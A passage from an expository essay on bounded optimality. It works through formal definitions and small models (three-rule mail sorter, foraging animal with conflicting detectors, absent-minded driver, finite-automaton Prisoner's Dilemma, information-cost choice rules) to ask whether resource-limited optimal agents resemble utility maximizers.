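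Above k = 1.2, the best program falls short of 0.7 by 0.49/k, so each doubling of speed halves the shortfall. But 0.7 is the quality of the best available rule, and a perfectly rational agent takes the best action for each problem, whether or not any of the three rules would select it. If the image of a letter always determines the right bin, that agent scores 1, and a machine limited to these three rules scores at least 0.3 lower at any speed. The bounded optimum approaches perfect rationality only if some program the machine can run computes the perfect agent function.

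Sometimes no program on any machine can compute perfectly rational behavior. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal learning agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. As Orseau and Ring point out, an agent built to that specification would compute forever and never act. Faster machines may run better approximations of AIXI, but no increase in speed would let them compute it exactly.

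A program can compute perfect play in chess by exhaustive search. If the search takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, a machine that doubled in speed every year would need about 166 years to become fast enough. Even then, exhaustive search would not be $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ for tournaments against human grandmasters. In a drawn position it treats all the drawing moves as equal, while $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$, the agent that earns the most points, would use knowledge of these opponents to pick the move they are most likely to answer badly.

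More speed can also change which of two agents is more capable. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) defines a system's "grasp" as its performance across different computation budgets, with the amount of outside information held fixed. One chess engine may play better with a small budget and another with a large one. Their curves then cross, as those of $r_2$ and $r_3$ do at k = 1.2, and neither engine is better at every budget.

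Sunehag also describes how stored results can replace calculation. A neural network that learned from the values an engine's search had assigned to moves can play strong chess without searching, because it retains some of the benefit of the earlier search. The best program for a large machine might therefore calculate very little when it decides, even in a task where its score is close to perfect.

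### Optimal up to a constant factor

If a 20 per cent faster chip changes the best program, results about exact optimality go out of date quickly. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a weaker standard, modelled on how computer scientists compare algorithms. For sorting n items, a method that takes about n log n steps counts as a real advance on one that takes n² steps, but doubling the speed of either method does not, because a new machine could do the same.

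Let n measure the complexity of an environment, and let V* be the lowest score a program gets in any environment of complexity n. Write kM for a version of machine M that is k times faster or has k times as much memory. By Definition 13, a program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal in the worst case if

$$\exists k, n_0\ \ \forall l', n: \quad n > n_0 \Rightarrow V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

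Once the complexity of the environments exceeds $n_0$, the program on a machine improved by a factor of k does at least as well in its worst case as any rival l′ does on the original machine. The same k must work for every rival and every complexity above $n_0$. A second version of the definition uses average scores instead of worst-case scores. Russell and Subramanian would be satisfied with such a program unless k were enormous.

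In ordinary complexity theory, giving a program k times longer to run is equivalent to improving the machine. That equivalence fails here because each program controls when it stops computing, and a program that stops early gains nothing from extra time. Improving the machine avoids this problem.

Theorem 8 connects asymptotic bounded optimality to classical complexity theory. In a classical task, a program receives a problem and scores a positive amount for a correct answer, which falls as the running time rises, and nothing for a wrong one. An algorithm is optimal in the classical sense exactly when it is asymptotically bounded-optimal for this kind of task. Let T(n) be a correct program's longest running time on problems of size n, and let T′(n) be another program's. The first program gets its lowest score on its longest run, which a machine k times faster shortens to T(n)/k. On that machine,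 it scores at least as high as the other program when T(n)/k is no longer than T′(n). This is equivalent to T(n) ≤ k T′(n), the condition that classically defines an optimal algorithm.

Bounded optimality compares programs only with other programs, so a boundedly optimal program can still perform far worse than a perfectly rational agent. An example is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Every known exact method takes exponentially longer as cities are added. If no fundamentally faster method exists, even the best exact algorithm will be far too slow on a large map, whereas a perfectly rational agent would give the route at once.

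Russell and Subramanian also looked for programs that work under any kind of time pressure. Their universal program runs a series of simpler programs, each optimal for a fixed deadline twice as long as the one before. With the three rules and deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, it does nothing, runs $r_1$, runs $r_1$ again, and then runs $r_3$. Running $r_1$ twice is wasteful, but $r_1$ is the best rule for both the 2-second and the 4-second deadline.

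On a machine four times as fast, the universal program reaches an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The list $r_1r_2$ on the original machine reaches 0.2 after two seconds and 0.5 after seven, so the universal program's answer is never worse. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in a ten-second period, the universal program scores about 0.55 on average. The best program designed for that deadline scores 0.58 on the faster machine and 0.25 on the original.

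The factor of 4 is the product of two factors of 2. Suppose a rival acts at time t. The first deadline in the series at or after t is less than 2t. All the programs up to and including the one with that deadline take less than twice the deadline in total, just as 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is less than 2 × 8. The total is therefore under 4t, so a machine four times as fast finishes by t. If the simpler programs are optimal only up to some constant, the 4 is multiplied by the largest such constant.

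The program still needs a rule for when to stop. With uncertain deadlines, it stops when the deadline signal arrives (Theorem 10). When the penalty for delay follows a known pattern, someone has to give the program an aspiration level, and it acts on the first answer that reaches that level (Theorem 9). This is Simon's satisficing, but with the level calculated from the best program for that pattern. In the simulated mail sorter, the universal program on a machine four times as fast had higher throughput and accuracy than the optimal programs on the original machine at every arrival rate tested.

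Russell and Subramanian speculated, without proof, that asymptotically optimal designs should stay stable over fairly wide changes in machine speed, memory and environmental complexity. They expected this to hold if the machine is neither so small that a slight improvement changes the best design nor so powerful that it can compute classically optimal decisions in time. If they are right, faster hardware would not steadily move good designs toward explicitly calculating expected utility. That shift might happen only once a machine had become very powerful for its task.

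### When the task grows with the machine

Suppose that finding the best plan means checking all $2^n$ possible sequences of $n$ yes-or-no choices. A machine that can check a million sequences in the time available covers about a thousandth of a task with 30 choices. If the machine doubles in speed and the task gains one choice, it still covers a thousandth. If the task gains two choices with each doubling, the share halves every time. At either rate, exhaustive search never catches up. The size of the loss depends on the program, since a good one may check a thousandth that includes a good plan and so lose little.

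Tasks get harder partly because people give better machines harder jobs, and partly because rivals buy better machines too. *Look Back* (2026) studies a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, where each agent's reward also depends on other agents with the same computing capacity. To predict its reward, an agent would have to simulate all the others, each as large as itself. If every agent's capacity doubles, each still falls short of what it needs by the same factor.

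*Look Back* proposes a way around this. After the agent observes what the others did, it works out how the result would have differed if it had chosen another action, so its model can take the others' contributions as given. In the experiments, such models were easier to learn than ordinary predictive ones, even with many agents, and agents learned from less real experience. But the agent is still learning from hindsight, whereas a perfectly rational agent would have used whatever it could infer about the others before it acted.

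An older result shows that the effect of more computing power depends on whether the task grows too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. If two players with unlimited computing power play a known number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium. Each knows that the other will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

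The effect of more computing power depends on whether the game also gets longer. If the number of rounds stays fixed while the players' memories grow, the players eventually become equivalent to unlimited ones and defect. If the number of rounds grows fast enough to keep the number of states below the exponential bound, the cooperative equilibrium survives however large the memories become.

### A world larger than any agent in it

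Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, expect that tasks will generally remain too complex for machines to solve perfectly, even as computing power grows. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), a notice from a Canadian AI institute, describes a talk on the "big world hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, the world in many problems is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or the long-run value of every situation. Javed and Richard Sutton developed the idea in a 2024 paper.

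If the hypothesis is right, an agent should keep learning instead of settling on one solution. A delivery driver who can't memorize every street in the country learns the streets on this week's route and forgets last week's. With more memory she could remember more streets, but she would still have to choose which ones.

Vincent (2026) explains in a call for papers, *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026*, that experimenters can create a big world by giving the environment more resources than the agent. In one such problem, the agent predicts a changing quantity from noisy readings. A method called Kalman filtering is optimal if the agent's capacity is unlimited. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) derives the exact best predictor for an agent with limited capacity, under certain technical conditions.

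Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that limits imposed by the experimenter can be arbitrary, and that such limits restrict how much an agent can gain from being scaled up. They instead derive the limit from the agent's position inside its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells could in principle be an agent, with the rest of the grid as its world. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that however large this finite patch is, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent cannot produce.

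To show that this limit can matter, they define a goal called interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but can be predicted from its past. In the version the agent can estimate, the score is the prediction error of a copy that has stopped learning, minus the error of the agent as it continues to learn. An agent that stops learning has the same errors as its frozen copy, so it scores zero. Theorem 2 states that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its finite capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

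The theorem holds for agents of any size, but its conclusion depends heavily on the goal. Interactivity rewards continual change, so an agent that stops changing is bound to do poorly. An agent in the same infinite grid whose sole goal was to keep one nearby cell black might need only a small, fixed program. It would gain nothing from a larger one, because it would not need the behaviours it could not produce. Lewandowski and colleagues also tested interactivity as a goal for neural networks that observed only their own actions. Standard deep networks failed to sustain it, but deep linear networks, which are much simpler, succeeded and scored higher with more layers.

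*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for caution. An agent that sees only part of its world might in principle have to remember its entire history, and there are infinitely many possible histories. The paper studies small, finite summaries of the history that still support near-optimal decisions. Similarly, someone crossing a road can track a few nearby cars and ignore the others in the city. An agent can therefore find the best decision in a world far too large for it to model.

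An agent cannot fully model itself, however simple the world around it. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, contrasts an agent larger than its environment with an agent inside it. The larger agent can hold an exact model of the environment and think through the consequences of every action. For an agent inside the environment, an exact model would have to include the agent, so the self-model alone would be as large as the whole agent. Adding memory doesn't solve this problem, because it also makes the agent larger.

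Orseau and Ring's measure of intelligence takes this idea furthest. They begin with bounded optimality and limit the agent to a fixed number of computing steps per turn and a fixed amount of memory. Next they move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then read and alter them. Finally, they let the environment carry out the agent's computation as well. The designer chooses only the initial program $\pi_1$, which must fit within a given length, and the environment determines everything after that. The value of a history up to time t is

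$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's state at time t, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces that state, given what came before. The utility function u scores the history, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much each moment counts. The formula contains no separate machine and no fixed time limit, because the environment determines what computation the agent gets.

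Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with an agent in the Game of Life that has a "heart", a particular pattern of cells. Utility is 1 while the pattern survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy it. The best initial program is the one that keeps the heart intact longest on average, and again it need not represent the utility function.

In this setting, an agent's computing power depends partly on what it does, since it may be able to improve the device that runs it, or lose that device. Perfect rationality also becomes harder to apply. Definition 5 ranks agent functions, which is possible only if the score depends on behaviour alone. An environment that can read the agent's code may treat two agents differently even if they would behave identically. Orseau and Ring note that for any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward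 of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in all environments, no matter how much it computes.

### The case for studying unlimited agents first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has defended the study of agents with unlimited computing power as a first step. He argues that if researchers cannot write a program that would solve a problem on an infinitely large computer, they are confused about the kind of thinking it requires and certainly cannot solve it on a real computer. For example, Edgar Allan Poe could not have written a chess program for any machine, because he did not have the idea of a search tree.

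Yudkowsky thinks there is more work to do after finding an unlimited solution. If the solution seems unsatisfactory, researchers should state exactly what is wrong with it and add a requirement that rules out the flaw. For example, one agent can check another by simulating it exactly only if the first agent is larger than the second. An agent that wants to build a successor more capable than itself therefore needs some other way to trust it, and a satisfactory solution must provide one.

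This argument is strong when one agent faces a fixed problem, since any program that runs on a small machine also runs on a large one. It does not apply to games in which everyone's computing power grows. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times has a cooperative equilibrium only if the players' computing power is limited. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the order in which to study problems, so it would be just as good if no real system ever came close to perfect rationality.

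A more direct defence of the ideal is that it predicts the direction in which agents change as they improve. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) provides a model of this. An agent has a habitual tendency p₀(a) to take each action a, and it can depart from habit only as far as its capacity to process information allows. If v(a) is the value of an action, the agent chooses it with probability

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\, e^{\beta v(a)}$$

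where β measures capacity. Take two actions that are equally habitual, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. With β = 0, the agent acts from habit and picks the better one half the time. With β = 1 it does so 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99 per cent. As β goes to infinity, the agent becomes the perfect maximizer of classical economics. Raising β never lowers the expected value of its choices.

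In this model, classical theory predicts the direction of improvement, even for agents far from the limit. But the model holds the task fixed and takes the value of every action as given. It also requires the agent's repertoire to include every useful action. An action with a habitual tendency of zero has zero probability at any capacity, just as the three-rule machine can never use a fourth rule.

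A better score also doesn't always come from a program that works more like the ideal. In the three-rule example, the best program above k = 1.2 just runs $r_3$, however fast the machine becomes. If $r_3$ is a lookup table, the agent's score approaches 0.7 without the agent ever comparing the expected utilities of two actions. Ideal theory can predict the rising scores here, but not how the program is built.

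### The difficulty of finding the best program

Finding the best program may be intractable, although both sides of this dispute tend to assume that development leads toward some optimum. Nobody could test every chess program that fits on even a small computer. Even with just two programs, if one wins only one more game per hundred than the other, a designer needs tens of thousands of games to be reasonably sure which is better.

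The situation is worse for more general agents. Orseau and Ring define the best agent with limited time and memory across all computable environments. They note that the definition is uncomputable, so no general procedure can identify the best agent, even though that agent is an ordinary program that a computer could run. An agent trying to optimize itself has a similar problem. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that an agent would need more resources than it has to compute its own interactivity exactly, so it has to approximate it.

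An inefficient program can still achieve great things by using a lot of computation, which Sunehag calls "grind". He cites OpenAI's report in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, using some 130 billion tokens of output in 88 hours. We cannot tell from the proof alone how much less computation a better program would have needed. Sunehag also argues that improvements can come faster even as each comparable one takes more total work, because more people and machines contribute. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that developers are getting close to the best program for their hardware.

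Falling short of the optimum may not matter much for capability. *An Advent of Thought* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Nobody ever found the best settings for its training, yet it became far better than any human. If perfect settings had halved the number of training games, they would have saved perhaps twelve hours.

In other cases, the shortfall grows as hardware improves. Suppose the designer of the three-rule machine never discovers $r_3$ and keeps running $r_2$. At normal speed, her program is bounded-optimal, with a score of 0.25. When the machine is ten times as fast, her program scores 0.475, but the best program would score 0.651. Her agent becomes more capable with every upgrade but falls further behind the bounded optimum. Its score approaches 0.5, which is below both the best score the machine could achieve and that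 of a perfectly rational agent.

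## Small models in which the best limited program does not look like a utility maximizer

Finding the best program is usually hopeless for a realistic machine, but for some very small agents it takes only a little arithmetic, and the best program can look irrational. One such agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Another tosses a coin at a junction where one turning is better than the other. Each runs the best program it can, because avoiding the apparent error would lower its score or take more time or memory than it has.

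### An optimal system made of conflicting parts

People often seem to be at odds with themselves, as when someone wants both to eat a cake and to keep to a diet. It is puzzling that evolution would produce such conflict, since it seems to leave an animal worse off. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making systems mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, an optimal system with a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. Conflict can therefore arise inside a collective even if natural selection acts only on the collective.

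A foraging animal with a very simple brain (not an example from their paper) shows how a limit can have this effect. The animal repeatedly chooses between two sites. Each site has scores for food, water and shelter, and its value is the sum of the three. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. The brain has one detector for food, one for water and one for shelter. Each detector can signal which site scores higher, but not by how much.

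The best rule for this brain is to go where at least two detectors point. Each signal carries the same weight on average, so two signals for one site outweigh one signal for the other. An animal that follows the rule gets sites worth 17.5 on average, compared with 15 for choosing at random and about 17.85 for a perfectly rational animal that added up the scores. The food detector behaves like an agent that cares only about food, favouring the site with more food even when the other site is far better overall. The detectors disagree in three quarters of all choices.

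One could object that "conflict" is only a way of describing the wiring. But the rule also affects behaviour. Take these three sites:

| Site | Food | Water | Shelter | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 7 | 14 |

The animal picks A over B because A has more food and more shelter. It picks B over C because B has more food and more water. But it picks C over A because C has more water and more shelter. No utility function can represent these choices, so the animal lacks property (a), consistent preferences over outcomes. It also lacks property (e), since a dealer could charge it a small fee for each swap from A to C to B and back to A.

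The animal could avoid such cycles by always following the same detector, but then its sites would be worth only about 16.67 on average. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting implies that it can't do better without cycles, because any rule that uses only these signals, never produces a cycle and agrees with the detectors when they are unanimous must follow a single detector every time. The animal would therefore lose 0.83 per choice by being consistent, which would leave it worse off unless dealers are common where it lives.

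The choice of C over A is a systematic mistake as Livnat and Pippenger (2008) use the term in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*. Such mistakes are repeatable and predictable, and they do not come from uncertainty or missing information. Livnat and Pippenger modelled networks with many components and showed that, for almost all behavioural tasks and a wide range of limits on the network's complexity, the best possible decision-makers make systematic mistakes.

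Simple counting makes this plausible. A brain that receives 20 yes-or-no signals can face about a million situations. If each situation has one right answer, yes or no, there are more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible tasks. But fewer than $2^{24{,}000}$ different networks can be built from 1,000 components that each combine two signals. So for nearly every task, no such network is right in every situation. A weakness of this argument is that nearly all of these tasks have no pattern. The tasks that animals and machines face have a lot of structure, so a small network might do many of them perfectly.

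### The best policy and the best action

In standard theory, an agent can optimize a long task one decision at a time. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that the agent can expect from situation s onward. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, says that

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. By this equation, an agent that picks the maximizing action in each situation also follows the best policy.

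The essay *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* argues that the equation no longer holds when an algorithm has to produce the policy and running that algorithm has downsides. Computing gives off heat, for example, so the agent might think less on an extremely hot day or pass the work to another computer. A perfectly rational agent would never use a computer, because it could simulate one in its head.

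The essay's main example uses SHA-3, a public procedure for scrambling data that is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to run backwards. The agent sees 512 scrambled bits and has to guess how many times the letter e appears in the original 512 bits when they are written in the symbols 0–9 and a–f. A perfectly rational agent would give the correct answer, which is 10 for the string in the essay. A limited program cannot undo the scrambling, and a table of stored answers could cover only a negligible share of the $2^{512}$ possible inputs. The best feasible program therefore probably gives the same guess for almost every input.

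The essay mistakenly gives that guess as 32, which is 512 bits divided by 16. Each symbol stands for four bits, so the original has 128 symbols and the best blind guess is 8, which is exactly right about one time in seven. The essay also doesn't formalize the argument, and a reader objected that several originals can produce the same scrambled output. A one-to-one scrambling function that was just as hard to reverse would remove that problem.

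The best action for this input is to say "10", which any program could do. The best feasible program still says "8", because no feasible program can tell which inputs call for a 10. Property (b) requires an agent to find suitable means in each situation, and the best program fails to do so here even though the means are trivial to carry out.

Bellman's equation can also fail in tasks that involve no hard computation. In the puzzle discussed in *the absent minded driver*, a driver comes to junction X and then, if he continues, to junction Y. Leaving the road at X is worth 0, leaving at Y is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. The driver cannot tell the junctions apart or remember whether he has already passed one. A driver with a normal memory would continue at X, leave at Y and collect 4. The forgetful driver has to use the same rule at both. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if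 he always continues he gets 1. But if he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is

$$p^2 + 4p(1-p)$$

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The best program for the driver is therefore to randomize.

Expected-utility theory normally gives no reason to randomize. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) explains that the expected utility of a random choice is an average of the options' expected utilities, so at least one option is as good as the random choice. The paper argues that this changes when an agent's memory is finite, because a randomizing device then provably helps even an otherwise ideal agent. If the driver tossed a coin once at home and followed the result at both junctions, his expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1. If he tosses at each junction, he sometimes continues at X and leaves at Y, which neither fixed rule allows.

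The driver could not find this policy by picking the best action at each junction. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. Of every five junctions he comes to, on average three will be X and two will be Y. Leaving now is therefore worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at X and 1 if he is at Y, which also averages 1.6. Since both actions look equally good, comparing them gives him no reason to continue two thirds of the time instead of always or never, and he has to compare whole policies to find one.

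One bit of memory would let him record that he had passed X. His payoff would then rise to 4, and he would no longer need the coin.

### Players who cannot count the rounds

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, more memory can make both players worse off. Suppose two players play 100 rounds. Each gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Perfectly rational players defect throughout and get 100 points each.

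Each player is now a finite automaton, the kind of limited machine that Neyman's theorem covers. Its internal state determines its move, and the other player's move determines its next state. One simple program, with only two states, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If both players run it, each gets 300 points.

A player could improve on this slightly by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, for a total of 302. But to do that it has to count the rounds. Its opponent has made the same move in every round, so it can count only with its own states, and counting to 100 takes 100 of them. A player with ten states that ever defects against this opponent must do so by the tenth round. If it waits until then, it gets 27 points from the first nine rounds, 5 from the tenth, and at most 90 from the rest, for a total of at most 122. As long as both players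 have fewer than 100 states, neither can gain by switching to another program.

Players that can count to 100 need a more complicated arrangement. For example, they can begin with a long, irregular sequence of moves that each has to memorize, which leaves too few states for counting. Neyman's theorem, which Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1994, guarantees a nearly cooperative equilibrium for these players too, as long as their number of states stays below the theorem's exponential bound. Russell and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. They attribute the result to the shift from choosing actions to choosing programs.

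Each program maximizes only its own player's score, given the other player's program and the limit on memory, though an observer who saw the two players cooperate might conclude that they cared about each other's scores. The limit makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

The game also bears on property (c), the pursuit of things that help with nearly any goal, because memory is one of those things. In the simple case, a player gains 2 points from the hundredth state if its opponent does not change. But if both players acquired so much memory that defection was the only equilibrium, each would lose about 200 points. A player may therefore have a reason to want more memory for itself, but a much stronger reason to want a limit on both players' memory.

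### A price on information

Forgetfulness is not the only possible reason to randomize. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, study an agent that pays for the information it uses in deciding. The agent starts with a probability Q(x) of taking each action x, which one can think of as habit. By deliberating, it changes these probabilities to P(x). It chooses P to maximize the "free energy", a term borrowed from physics:

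$$F(P) = \sum_x P(x)\, U(x) - \frac{D(P, Q)}{\alpha}$$

The sum is the expected utility, and 1/α is the price per unit of information. D(P, Q) is the number of units the agent uses to move away from habit:

$$D(P, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\, [\log P(x) - \log Q(x)]$$

The answer to a fair yes-or-no question contains about 0.69 nats of information. The best policy chooses x with probability P(x) proportional to $Q(x)\, e^{\alpha U(x)}$, which is the choice rule in *Choice at Finite Capacity* with α as the capacity. Every habitual action therefore keeps some probability as long as the objective penalizes the use of information.

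An agent chooses between two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and its habit is to choose the worse one 90 per cent of the time. The table shows its best policy as the penalty on information falls.

| Price per unit (1/α) | Chance of the better action | Information used | Cost | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
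| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.96 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | approaching 2.30 | approaching 0 | approaching 1 |

At a penalty of 0.5 per unit of information, the agent takes the better action slightly less than half the time. Always taking it would use 2.30 units and incur a penalty of 1.15, which is more than the action is worth. Always taking the worse action would also incur a small penalty, because it too differs from the agent's habit. The first small steps away from habit add almost nothing to the penalty, but each further step adds more than the last. The penalty rises so steeply near certainty that the agent never reaches certainty while the penalty per unit is positive. As the penalty per unit falls to zero, the agent's behaviour approaches that of a perfectly rational agent.

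Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a simple program that chooses in this way. It draws a candidate at random from Q and accepts it with probability

$$e^{\alpha (U(x) - U^*)}$$

where U* is the highest utility the agent could hope for. If it rejects the candidate, it draws another. In the two-action case with a price of 0.5, the program always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one about 14 per cent of the time. It needs four or five draws on average and ends up with the better action in 45 per cent of cases, as in the table.

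The program never compares candidates with each other, which saves a lot of work when there are many. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. A perfectly rational chooser would examine all million. With α = 10, the random program accepts a policy after about 19 draws on average, and the accepted policies have an average utility of about 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a policy picked at random. The number of draws depends on how common good policies are, not on the total number of policies.

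These programs look much more like utility maximizers than the forgetful driver does, since they calculate each candidate's utility. But their choices are still inconsistent. An agent that takes the better action 45 per cent of the time will choose differently on two identical occasions about half the time.

But the randomness depends heavily on how the model sets the penalty. The formula penalizes any departure from Q, while a computer that finds the better of two actions by a quick comparison faces no such penalty. Ortega and Braun defend the formula by relating α to the number of samples an agent draws before keeping the best one. They prove that the choice probabilities from sampling and from the formula become exponentially close as α grows. But their proof relies on both methods almost always picking the best action when α is large. It has little bearing on agents that can draw only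 a few samples, which behave most randomly.

The model also limits how widely one can apply the argument against the Bellman equation. If the agent pays for information separately at each step, a similar equation still holds. In a simplified notation, where each action a leads to a known situation s′, it is

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta(s)} \log \sum_a Q(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\beta(s)\,[r(s,a) + V(s')]\big)$$

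Here β(s) takes the place of α in situation s. When β(s) is positive infinity, the right-hand side becomes the maximum in the Bellman equation. As β(s) approaches zero, the formula gives a plain average, which suits a chance event such as a dice roll. As it goes to minus infinity, the formula gives the minimum, which suits a hostile opponent's move.

An agent of this kind can still work backwards from the end of a task, one step at a time, because its resource use is counted separately for each decision and it can observe which situation it is in. The forgetful driver does not know which situation he is in, and the program in the scrambling example has one fixed budget for all inputs. In those cases, improving one decision changes or displaces another, so the designer has to judge the policy as a whole.

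### When one sample is enough

Edward Vul and colleagues argued in *One and Done?* (2014) that when each sample takes time, deciding on very few samples, or even one, can be the best policy. On their view, people may act on a few imagined outcomes, drawn according to how likely they think each one is, rather than on exact probabilities. In *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014), Icard develops the related view that subjective probability consists in a tendency to produce such samples. On his account, a step of reasoning is worth taking only to the extent that it serves the agent's goals.

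Suppose an agent makes a long series of choices between two options, one of which is correct. Its evidence gives the first option a probability p of being correct, and p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that always chose the likelier option would be right 75 per cent of the time. A sampling agent draws k samples, each of which points to the first option with probability p, and follows the majority. If k is odd, the chance that it is right is

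$$\frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4(k+2)}$$

With one sample, the agent is right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a blind guess. Three samples raise this to 70 per cent and five to 71 per cent. The first sample provides two thirds of the improvement that sampling can give.

If time is limited, the agent should maximize correct choices per hour. Let each sample take a fraction c of the time needed to carry out a choice. This rate is then proportional to the formula above divided by 1 + ck. A single sample is best when c is between 1/39 and 1/3. The agent should guess blindly if c is larger and draw more samples if c is smaller. The best number of samples grows roughly with the square root of the sampling speed, so an agent that could draw 600 samples in the time it takes to act should draw only 13.

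An agent that decides on one sample will choose an option it considers 70 per cent likely to be right only 70 per cent of the time. If it faced the same choice twice, it would give different answers in 42 per cent of cases. To an observer, it would seem to have no settled preferences, although it is doing as well as its sampling speed allows.

The result applies to frequent choices with similar stakes. If a wrong answer to one question could do as much harm as a thousand ordinary errors, the best program would spend longer on that question, provided it could recognize the question with little computation. A very capable system might therefore make almost perfect decisions about large matters while still deciding carelessly about small ones.

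### What the designer's score leaves open

A defender of the utility-maximizing picture can reply that each of these programs still maximizes a score among the programs its machine can run. The foraging animal gets the most valuable sites its detectors allow, and the driver gets the highest payoff available to someone with no memory. The reply also covers the repeated game, where the maximum depends on the other player's program, and Ortega and Braun's model, where the score includes a penalty for processing information.

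The reply is correct, and it has consequences for behaviour. In the environments for which the designer chose the program, no other program on the same machine does better on average. An observer who knows the machine, the environments and the score can also predict how behaviour will respond to changes, without knowing anything about how the agent thinks. For example, if leaving the road at Y were worth 10 instead of 4, the driver's best probability of continuing would fall from 2/3 to 5/9.

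But the guarantee covers only average performance over those environments, not any single choice or any environment the designer left out. The foraging animal's program is the best one for random pairs of sites, yet a dealer can still exploit it.

The reply also implies very little about what is inside the agent. Russell and Subramanian start from what an agent does, and leave open "even whether it thinks at all". They cite Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department selects its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, notes that the utilities used to assess an agent need not be the agent's own, since they can come from an engineer's task specification or from how many offspring an animal has.

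Evolution is a familiar case where the score and the motives differ. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but humans want many other things, sometimes in odd ways. The leading example in *Information, evolution and utility* by Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) is that people's utilities often depend on conspicuous options they do not choose. A diner may be happy with a bowl of fruit until a waiter shows him a cake, and then enjoy the fruit less even though he turns the cake down. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why an evolutionary process might optimally produce motives that seem so dysfunctional.

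The programs in the small models also differ greatly in what they contain. The random search program calculates utilities explicitly. The driver's program consists of a single probability, which someone else could have worked out for him. The foraging animal has three detectors and a majority rule, and no part of its brain represents the total value of a site.

This difference matters when circumstances change, for example if the animal moves to a warm valley where shelter is worthless. A brain that computed a weighted sum of the three scores could adapt by setting one weight to zero. With the detectors and the majority rule, the brain will keep giving shelter a full vote until something rewires it. It has no stored goal from which it could work out that shelter no longer matters, so it also has no goal to protect from change in the way property (d) describes.

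## Whether coherence arguments apply to agents that pay for thinking

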